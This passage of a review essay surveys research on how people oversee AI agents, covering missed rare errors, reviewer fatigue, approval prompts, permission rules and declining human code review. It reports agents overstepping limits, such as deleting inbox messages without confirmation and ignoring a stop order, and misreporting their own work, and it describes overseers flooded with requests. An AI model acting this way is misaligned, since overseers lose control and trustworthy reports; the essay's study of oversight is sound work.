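Haste may explain part of this. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people had often seen the rare item but pressed "no" too quickly out of habit. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) repeated the test with more realistic baggage images, and people missed many rare items even when they could correct themselves.

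The effect also seems to occur outside the laboratory. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer into a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. The later session also differed from ordinary work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

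Further experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 suggested that when targets are rare, people mainly become more reluctant to report them, which is a change in response bias rather than sensitivity. If the same happens to reviewers of agents' work, urging them to be more suspicious would help them catch some of the errors they now miss, but it would also cause more false alarms.

It is uncertain how far this applies to agents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made half of the outputs wrong, and Dissanayake and colleagues gave every participant a silent error in two of six tasks. Neither study varied how often the agent failed, so they don't show what happens as errors become rarer. The closest evidence comes from the programming study, which found tentative signs that people relax again after a single correct result. Reviewing a run also differs from scanning a picture, because it takes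 minutes instead of seconds and the reviewer often doesn't know what the error would look like. Still, an experiment in which half the outputs are wrong may well overstate the share of errors people would catch when checking a reliable agent.

### What each caught error costs

In another invented example, an agent's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, and the share of errors its reviewers catch falls from 60% to 30% because they check less and rarely find anything.

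| Per 1,000 outputs | 20% wrong, 60% caught | 2% wrong, 30% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 120 | 6 |
| Errors missed | 80 (8%) | 14 (1.4%) |
| Reviews per error caught | about 8 | about 167 |

The agent and reviewer together are much safer than before, since undetected errors fall from 8% of outputs to 1.4%. But the reviewer now catches only 6 errors per 1,000 outputs, down from 120. If each review takes five minutes, catching one error now takes nearly 14 hours, up from about 40 minutes.

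Nearly half of that increase would occur even if reviewers stayed just as alert. If they still caught 60% of errors, they would need about 83 reviews to catch one. At that rate, an employer could reasonably stop checking every output and concentrate on those where an error would be expensive.

The lower error rate can also mislead people if they give a better agent more work. At 1.4%, the new agent's undetected errors outnumber the old agent's once the new agent produces about six times as many outputs.

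### Workload and fatigue

In everyday programming, the time that AI tools save doesn't clearly go into more review. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed developers at two points in time, found that the balance of their work shifted from creating code to verifying it, though not because they reviewed more code. They described spending less effort on routine programming, which would by itself make verification a larger share of their work.

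Some people check more because they have to answer for the result. One practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described going through results line by line for this reason and said, "I have to work harder, I feel like, with AI." Under the stopping rule, accountability raises the stakes, so people make more checks, which also makes the work more tiring.

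Fan, Liu, Pan and Zhang studied this burden in *When Help Hurts*, a paper at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction. According to a summary on the CHI 2026 map website, 60 people each did three Python tasks. The researchers compared no AI help with three kinds of help from the same language model: inline suggestions, a chat window and a structured way of writing prompts. Despite the title, AI help made people faster, made their code more correct and lowered their workload.

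The harm in the title is stress and fatigue, which rose from task to task. To see whether checking contributed, Fan and colleagues built an index of "verification load" from failed attempts, the time before the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses and switches between activities. The index statistically accounted for part of the rise. This fits the idea that checking is tiring, but hard tasks also lead to more failures and rewriting. The study took place mostly in single sessions, so it can't show how people cope after months of reviewing.

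People may not notice the extra effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read six pieces of Java code, three of them with the chatbot Gemini available on a second screen. A small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated every few seconds, and the student pressed a button each time. Slower responses suggest that the main task is taking more of the student's attention.

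Students responded 11.2% more slowly when they had AI help. In the quiz after each reading, when Gemini was no longer available, they were still 6.9% slower if they had used it beforehand. They didn't rate the work as significantly harder or easier, so the "feeling easier" in the paper's title is an overstatement.

The extra load didn't measurably improve quiz scores, which averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI help and 3.23 without it. Many students had perfect scores, so the quiz could easily have missed a benefit on harder code. The slower responses may also come from moving between two screens rather than from checking what Gemini wrote. White and colleagues report that about a quarter of the students read the explanations instead of the code, so a higher load doesn't guarantee careful reading. The students were not looking for planted errors or supervising an agent, so the study provides little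 evidence about how well people detect errors. It does suggest that reviewers shouldn't rely on feeling tired to decide when to take a break.

### Whether overseeing wears down the skill it needs

Fatigue usually passes with rest, but reviewers could also lose the ability to do the work they are checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand tasks to an agent get less practice at looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and noticing when something is wrong. Experts lose these skills, and beginners may never acquire them. Both then fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent followed its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

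Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careless approval more likely. The paper presents this as a possibility and doesn't document a case.

In the checking model, fatigue would mainly reduce the number of checks, while a loss of skill would make each check less likely to expose an error. The programming study offers some evidence that skill matters, because advanced programmers fixed more of the silent errors than beginners did. But the study compared different people, so it doesn't show that an advanced programmer will fix fewer errors after a year of reviewing an agent's code.

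The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Much of the evidence it cites comes from other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their work, and studies of people using AI systems to do a task. One of these studies found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that does not show that reviewers miss more of an agent's errors. The claim that people lose skills they stop using is better supported than the claim that overseeing an agent itself erodes those skills. A person who supervises an agent for part of the week and does the same work unaided for the rest might lose little.

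Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while keeping track of a whole plan. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are needed, but point out that reviewers need the skill to use them. Both replies are plausible, but depend on how much skill people lose.

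To find out, researchers would have to follow reviewers for months. They could assign some people only to oversee an agent and have others regularly do the task themselves, then compare how many planted errors each group catches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly practice unaided, take breaks and rotate between tasks. An employer that first adopted these measures for only some of its teams could run much of this experiment.

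## Supervising and approving actions while the agent runs

A review after the run comes too late to stop a payment or an email, so people also oversee agents before they start and while they work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits in advance, worked on the plan with the agent, watched it run and reviewed its work afterwards.

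### What the person sees and decides

A designer can involve the person in at least five ways, and can combine them.

| Design | What the person sees | What the person decides | What the person can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | The intended steps, before any of them runs | Whether the approach is right | Choices that come up later, and steps the agent carries out badly |
| Approve every step | One proposed action at a time | Whether to allow it | The combined effect of steps that each look fine |
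| Approve risky steps only | The actions that the software flags | Whether to allow them | Risky actions that the software lets through |
| Set rules in advance | Kinds of action, such as spending money | Which kinds to allow, forbid or decide on case by case | Cases that don't fit the rule |
| Watch and interrupt | The live browser or a running list of actions | When to step in | Anything that happens while they look elsewhere |

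Approving a plan takes little time, but the agent makes many of its choices afterwards. A plan to find the aquarium's prices and calculate the savings would have looked the same whether or not the agent later left the residency box unticked.

Approving each step covers such choices only if the prompt describes them accurately. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use three existing agents. The most common error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the action it took on the screen. In a travel task, for example, the list gave July 4 as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9. A person approving that step from its description would have approved the wrong date.

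The approval prompt may also go to someone who did not set the task. In a Microsoft computer-use tool, the agent sends its requests to the supervisor named in the settings, who may know little about the task's purpose.

People who supervise an agent by watching and interrupting it have to decide for themselves when to check. *Sidekick* (2026) distinguishes people who follow a computer-use agent's progress from people who leave it running and do something else, and reports that agents running in the background did not clearly show how far along they were or when they had finished. Six of the eight people in the study by Zhou and colleagues said they were unsure when to check, even though they could take over at any time.

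All of these designs depend on software that enforces the person's decision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the agent to interpret, and nothing blocked the deletions.

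Designers can also make a missed error less harmful. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents use reversible actions where possible, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message or moving a file to the recycle bin instead of erasing it. The person can then review the finished work and still prevent the harm.

### Fewer problematic actions, but little help in stopping them

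*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these strategies with 48 participants, who supervised an agent in a live web environment. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. The researchers separately measured how often the agent took a problematic action and how often participants corrected one once it was visible.

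The choice of strategy affected how often agents took problematic actions more reliably than it affected how well participants intervened. Agents took such actions less often under plan-based strategies, but participants did not become correspondingly better at intervening when they occurred.

Either improvement would reduce harm. In a hypothetical case, an agent takes a problematic action in 40 of 100 runs and its supervisor stops half of them, so 20 go through. If a better plan cuts the number of problematic actions to 20 and the supervisor still stops half, 10 go through. A designer who looked only at the final count might conclude that supervisors had improved, and might then rely on them in situations that no plan could anticipate.

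Participants' accounts suggest that intervening was difficult, even with the controls available, partly because people had to recognize during the run when their judgement was needed. A pause button provides only some of what Data & Society (2026) argues people need, which is to know what a system can do, see what it is doing, have control over it and act in time.

No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on context. Involving people can still improve an agent's results for reasons other than catching errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite three systems, including Magentic-UI, that performed better with people involved than with the agent alone. People also contribute preferences and knowledge that the agent lacks.

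### Letting people write the rules

Rules set in advance could spare people many prompts and stop harmful actions even when nobody is watching. Yan tested this in August 2026 in an experiment with 113 US adults who did not work in software. Yan preregistered the predictions and planned analyses before the main data collection.

Everyone supervised the same simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions related to a trip. The task required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading private messages.

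One group allowed or denied every action. A second group saw only the actions a language model had flagged. The model let eight required actions run and flagged the other ten, including all seven that overreached. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, ran automatically.

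| Measure | Approve every action | Model flags actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Mean time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of people with the screening model (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some later participants only for the rules group, which weakens the randomization, but the result was similar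 among the 94 people who were originally assigned at random.

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and 16 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" is understandable for a category like spending, where "never" would have blocked the airport ride and "allow" would have let the insurance through. But nothing in the task required access to private information, so "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions without interfering with the task. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They did not know which actions were coming and may have wanted to be able to allow access if it was needed.

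It is less clear why they then approved so much. The strictest people may have chosen "never" and so received no prompts, leaving the more permissive people to answer them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the table counts actions stopped by "never" rules as blocked, and the group still did worst. These participants also don't seem to have rushed, since they spent about 9 seconds on each prompt, compared with about 8 in the group that approved every action (both calculated from Yan's totals). Perhaps people who had set their own rules felt already protected, but the experiment did not test this.

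In the second group, the model had found every overreaching action, so 7 of the 10 prompts were for actions that nobody had asked for. People still approved almost half of those. Real screening is less dependable than the model was here. Yan cites a stress test in which automated permission systems missed some actions in deliberately ambiguous prompts.

Some of the approvals were probably sensible. An action that goes beyond the task may still be welcome, and 88% of the people asked to approve every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, the approval rates for overreaching actions fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order as in the table. Yet participants also approved actions they had rejected when asked about similar situations before the task. In the rules group, 56 prompts concerned an action the participant had said the assistant should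 never take, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, or cared less because no real money or data was at stake.

All three designs let most of the required actions through. People who had to review every action refused about 6% of the required ones, compared with about 3% in the group with the screening model. In the rules group, "never" rules blocked 11 of 385 required actions. Completion remained high overall.

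Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control. Their ratings of control, effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the system did not differ reliably between the group that wrote rules and either of the other two. People who let most of the overreach through therefore felt about as much in control as everyone else.

Yan assigned each tool's category by hand in the experiment, but a real system would also have to work out the categories. In a separate test, a language model categorized 120 tools using their names, descriptions and input formats. Under a simulated "never" rule for each type of action, the model's mistakes let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked and blocked 4% of the others. Sending the model's uncertain cases to the user reduced the share wrongly let through to 11%, but created more prompts.

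### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

A person watching an agent usually looks where the agent is working. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this focus when websites use dark patterns, which are manipulative designs such as a pre-ticked box that shares the customer's data unless the customer notices it.

The researchers built 16 websites with one manipulative design each. Twenty-two participants did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on the other eight by watching a recording they could pause. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as an objection.

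Participants avoided the manipulation more often when supervising the agent than when working alone, averaging 85% and 72% across the 16 tasks. The rate was higher with supervision in ten tasks, the same in four and lower in two. The paper's claim of an improvement in 14 tasks includes the four ties. Only about 11 people did each task under each condition, so the figures for single tasks are rough.

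The agent accounts for some of the improvement. In an earlier part of the study, Operator had avoided 11 of the manipulations without supervision and had stopped to ask the user in the other five tasks. In those five tasks, people avoided the manipulation 33% of the time on average when working alone and 54% when supervising. Asking for confirmation at the right moment probably helped, but people still accepted the manipulation nearly half the time.

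Participants often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This protected them from manipulations they hadn't noticed, but it left the task unfinished. The avoidance rate doesn't account for unfinished tasks or false alarms.

Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Four participants looked only at the product Operator had selected, without comparing it with others, and two inspected only the tab it had opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted Operator's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website, noticed that the bags might be a smaller size, and said they would not have chosen those bags. When asked, participants said they had not noticed a manipulative design in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did themselves.

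The display may have contributed to this. It showed the agent's written plan beside the live page, so participants had to split their attention, and some followed only the plan.

### When to ask for confirmation

If people can't watch constantly, the software has to determine when to call them back. Frequent checks interrupt people and slow the task, while a single check at the end may come after the agent has built many steps on an early mistake. Seven of the eight people in the first study by Zhou and colleagues disliked checking only at the end.

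The researchers noticed that most people dealt with errors in the same order. They confirmed whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, read through the run from the beginning to find the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the remaining steps. Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that places checks where they minimize the expected time. If each kind of cost is the same at every step, the expected time from a verified step i, with the next check after step j, is:

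T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i) × D + K + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)]

C is the time it takes to confirm the result at the check. P is the probability that the agent has made no error since step i, and V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step j. The sum covers every step m where the first error could be, and F(m) is the probability of finding it there. If the first error is at step m, the person inspects the steps up to m (D seconds each) and explains the correction (K), and the agent redoes steps m to j (R seconds each). Work then continues from the last correct step. An algorithm calculates these times backwards from the end of the task and picks the best next check for each starting point.

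If an agent makes its first mistake at step 6 of a 20-step task and the person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 15 steps. With an extra check after step 10, it redoes five before continuing.

Whether the extra check is worthwhile depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose each step succeeds 97% of the time, inspecting a step takes 5 seconds and redoing one takes 20. The chance of an error in the first ten steps is then 26%, and the extra check saves about 62 seconds on average, ignoring second errors, so a 30-second confirmation is worthwhile. If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, the check saves only about 12 seconds, so the same confirmation isn't worthwhile. A more reliable agent should therefore ask for confirmation less often, at least if time is the only consideration.

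Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person worked both with checks placed by the model and with a check only at the end. The model's checks reduced the average completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The experiment didn't test the same number of checks at regular intervals, so the benefit may come from having any checks along the way rather than from where the model put them.

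The model also assumes that a person who checks a step always judges it correctly. In the first study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. If a person approves a faulty step, the model treats everything up to that point as correct, and no one is told to recheck it. The error could then be harder to find than if no one had checked the step.

The model also leaves out harm that the agent can't undo. Redoing steps may correct a shopping cart, but it doesn't take back a payment or an email. A designer would need a check before such actions even if the schedule that saves the most time doesn't include one.

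### Habituation and approval rates

People may also respond less carefully to approval prompts as they see more of them, which psychologists call habituation. A developer who has allowed an agent to run the same harmless test 30 times may press "allow" on the next request before reading what it would delete. Habituation differs from the complacency and rare-error effects described earlier because repetition itself makes the response automatic, but all three could occur together.

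*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes reviewer fatigue in a model of approval prompts. In this model, the reviewer's attention is limited, so sending more actions for approval can make the whole system less safe. The paper concludes that an agent's safeguards should limit how many requests they pass on, because an attacker could otherwise flood the reviewer with requests and a dangerous one might be approved.

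Yan's experiment doesn't show such an effect. The people who faced the most prompts, 18 each, blocked the most overreach. But they spent less than two and a half minutes on their decisions, so the result is weak evidence about people who answer prompts all day. The groups also differed in more than the number of prompts.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. In Yan's data, people asked to approve every action allowed about 73% of all requests, while people with the screening model allowed about 59% (both rates calculated from the published figures). Yet the group with the screening model approved a larger share of the overreaching actions (46% against 40%). Its overall rate was lower because the model had already let most of the required actions through without a prompt.

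Like accuracy, the approval rate depends heavily on the base rate, here the share of requests that overreach. Suppose only one request in 50 overreached, and people still approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the overreaching ones. They would approve 93% of all requests. A perfect reviewer, who refused every overreaching action and nothing else, would have a higher approval rate, 98%. Someone who pressed "allow" without reading would approve 100%.

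Switching to automatic approval is just as ambiguous. A developer may do it out of fatigue, or because the agent is working on a copy of the project where mistakes are easy to undo. To tell careful approval from careless approval, an employer would need to know how often people refuse requests they should refuse. The employer could occasionally insert a harmless test request that clearly exceeds the task and count how many people approve it.

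## Evidence from everyday work with agents

In everyday work, unlike in the experiments, nobody has a list of which outputs are wrong. If a team corrects 30 of an agent's errors in a month, it may have caught 30 out of 40 or 30 out of 300, and its records would look the same either way. None of the field studies below used planted errors to measure what share reviewers caught.

Studies of everyday work with agents rely on events that leave a record. Most are about programming, where agents are in wide use. JetBrains (2026), a company that sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly. Developers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can comment on before someone merges it into the shared code. If a merged change causes trouble, a developer can revert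 (undo) it.

Researchers can count merges, reverts and the times a user tells an agent it made a mistake, but these measure error detection only indirectly. A merged change may be correct or may contain an error the reviewer missed. A rise in reverts may mean that more errors got through review, or that people became better at noticing them afterwards.

### How developers say they review

The developers Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely watched their agents work. They split projects into small tasks, so each run ended quickly, and then reviewed the result. They found the agent's code harder to review than their own. One participant spent quite some time working out how to make a very small change, such as to a font size, because the agent had written the code. When a developer asked the agent to fix a problem, it might also change other parts of the code, so the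 developer had to review everything again.

Participants coped by taking shortcuts. Some checked the plan they had agreed on with the agent and assumed the agent had followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the agent's summary or the list of functions it had written. The earlier experiments showed that a plan can leave out the choice that turns out to be wrong, and that silent errors can pass the tests.

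Participants also trusted the agent when they knew too little to judge its work. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." That review would look complete on record, but a newcomer to a language may not recognize a mistake. Another participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is useful evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

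Not everyone relied on shortcuts. One participant read and approved every line in serious projects, because colleagues made decisions that depended on the participant knowing exactly how the code worked. Several developers checked prototypes much less than code that had to fit into an existing product. Dhanorkar and Passi consider the shortcuts necessary adaptations to an unmanageable amount of material. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

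In a more recent study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found similar habits in a larger group. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. In the survey, 73.9% said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand, 67.0% looked at its reasoning, logs or steps, and 39.1% used another tool or agent to check its work. Most (62.6%) doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

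Of the 107 people who answered the later questions, 42.1% said they sometimes reduced or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The question didn't measure how often each person did this, so the share of reviews affected is unknown. Someone who skips the reasoning may still read the changed code.

Respondents adjusted their effort largely in line with the stopping rule described earlier. About 70% watched the agent more closely when the work was important or risky, and 32% watched it less closely once it had proved reliable. But deadlines also reduced checking, whatever the stakes. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some code, so they tested that it worked and shipped it without reading any of it.

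People may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which reviewers' behaviour differed from their stated intentions. In their own survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully. They also cite a report that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its prompts, though both careful and careless users could approve that many. They recruited respondents through personal contacts and social media, so the survey's percentages may not hold for developers in general.

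### What developers object to

Conversation logs don't rely on people to describe their own behaviour, but they show only the errors that someone mentioned. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 publicly shared sessions from 1,639 code repositories. It defined "misalignment" as a breakdown that became visible when the developer objected to something or corrected the agent. A language model picked out possible cases, and a second pass discarded those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

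| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% |
| It misunderstood what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| It misdiagnosed the state of the project | 11.6% |
| It did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% |
| It ran a faulty command or misused a tool | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode could belong to several categories.

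Faulty code accounts for less than a fifth of the episodes, but it may be a larger share of agents' actual errors. A developer who asks for a minimal change and gets a large one can see the problem immediately and is likely to complain. A developer who spots a small bug may fix it in the editor without telling the agent, and a bug the developer misses leaves no trace in the logs. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the gap left by unreported fixes, noting that their logs capture broken instructions more completely than minor coding errors.

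The same applies to misreported work. In typical cases, the agent claimed that a feature worked, and the developer tested it and replied that it still failed. But most self-reports merely leave something out, which gives the developer less to object to.

The conversation showed that someone had resolved the problem in only 9.3% of episodes (1,504). In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed it after the developer objected; in 5.5%, the developer took over; and in 3.0%, the agent corrected itself. The researchers counted only problems that a developer had raised, so mistakes that an agent repaired before anyone complained would not usually appear in the data. These percentages therefore don't measure how many errors users catch or how many of their own errors agents correct.

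The damage figures also cover only errors that people noticed, so they would leave out a bug that surfaced months after the session. In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust. In 8.4%, the problem caused damage that was easy to undo, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to undo, such as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

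The number of objections per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents may have improved, or developers may have been checking less, but the logs don't show which. Cases where agents broke instructions or misreported their work made up a growing share of the problems.

Developers raised about 13 problems per 100 messages when they used an agent inside a code editor, and about 5 when they used one from the command line. Command-line users tend to delegate larger tasks and work less closely with the agent, so the lower figure could mean either that the agent made fewer mistakes or that people supervised it less. When agents did cause damage, those on the command line more often affected systems outside the project (7.8% of damaging episodes, against 1.6% in editors).

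Such counts also depend on what qualifies as an objection. Tang and colleagues took some of their sessions from an existing collection, SWE-chat. The SWE-chat paper had reported that users pushed back in 41% of turns. The two projects used different methods, so neither rate can serve as a standard estimate of how often people correct agents.

### Twice the output with half as many more reviewers

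Even careful reviewers may be unable to keep up with what agents produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. By the end of the study period, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

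| Measure | Before | April 2026 or end of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Each active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. The company also had more developers, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

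These percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code. If the share without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total roughly tripled, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. By the same rough calculation, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. Reviewers therefore did more work in total, but each change was less likely to get their attention.

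Reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient with AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as others to get a human review. The AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The decline in human review seems to have come from the company's overall volume and its new procedures, which included automatic approval of some changes.

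*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) similarly found that, across 224 organizations, people typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests that showed signs of AI use than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it reflects how certain people work more than how reviewers treat AI code. However, reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time.

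Open-source projects may check less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI were closed without an explicit review. Maintainers may still have read the code before merging it, since they can do so without leaving a comment or a formal approval.

### What flat revert rates could mean

The company's figures showed no obvious deterioration with less human review. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change decreased slightly.

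One explanation is that quality held up. Agents may have made fewer mistakes, and the AI reviewers may have caught errors that people used to catch. Another is that more errors got through and were found later or never. The next table uses invented numbers to show how both could produce the same revert rate. In each column, developers use reverts to fix a quarter of the errors found after merging and fix the rest in other ways.

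| Per 1,000 proposed changes | Before | Quality held | Errors stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes containing an error | 100 | 57 | 100 |
| Stopped in review | 60 | 17 | 30 |
| Merged with an error | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Error comes to light later | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reverted | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Error still unnoticed | 20 | 20 | 50 |

Review catches 30% of errors in both later scenarios, down from 60%. In the "quality held" column, the agent makes fewer mistakes, so the same number get through review as before. In the last column, the agent is no better than before, and people notice a smaller share of the errors after merging, perhaps because fewer people know the code. The number of unnoticed errors more than doubles, but the number of reverts stays the same.

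He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored pull request, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is evidence against a wave of errors that surfaced quickly. But the data didn't show which files each fix changed, so the fixes can't be tied closely to earlier changes.

The larger rise in bug fixes gives some support to the less favourable explanation. By April 2026, AI use had raised developers' bug-fix pull requests to an estimated 2.6 times their previous level, and pull requests of all kinds to an estimated 1.8 times. The extra fixes may have repaired new errors in AI-written code, or agents may have helped developers fix old bugs that nobody had had time for. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no records of the reported bugs.

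Reverts are also an incomplete measure because developers often repair a faulty change with another change instead of undoing it. When the number of pull requests is growing quickly, reverts of last month's work also make up a smaller share of this month's total. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but that their measures could miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

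The evidence also comes from a single company that put no limit on spending on AI tools. Other companies may have less automated review or more old code. To learn how many errors people miss, a company could ask experienced developers to closely re-examine a random sample of merged changes, including those that had caused no complaints.

### More code than finished software

In a much larger group of developers, AI tools increased the amount of code written far more than the amount of software released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Adopting successive tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, raised the number of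 commits (saved sets of changes) by 180% in total, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, and the two are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that one can't replace the other at all. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows what this implies:

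output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to only 1.21, and even an unlimited supply of code can't raise it above 1.26 unless people also do more.

This fits the idea that review limits output, but it doesn't show that review catches errors. Code may wait in a queue and then get through unread, as the approvals without comment at He and colleagues' company suggest. Developers may also write code they never intend to release, or put more changes into each release. The data contain only indirect signs of quality. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces studied. Poor quality could explain this, but so could the difficulty of getting a new app noticed.

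Developers' sense of their speed is not a reliable substitute for such measurements. In 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers. Salerno et al. report that early-2025 AI tools slowed these developers down in repositories they knew well, even though they believed the tools had made them more productive. He et al. put the slowdown at 19%.

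The trial measured developers' actual and perceived speed, but doesn't establish whether they missed errors. The 19% result also may not apply to newer agents. By April 2026, using AI had raised developers' pull request output by 46%, according to the more cautious estimate by He and colleagues. The gain in repositories created before 2022 was small and not statistically significant, which may help explain why experienced developers working on mature projects gained so little in the earlier trial.

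### Reviewing agents in a biology laboratory

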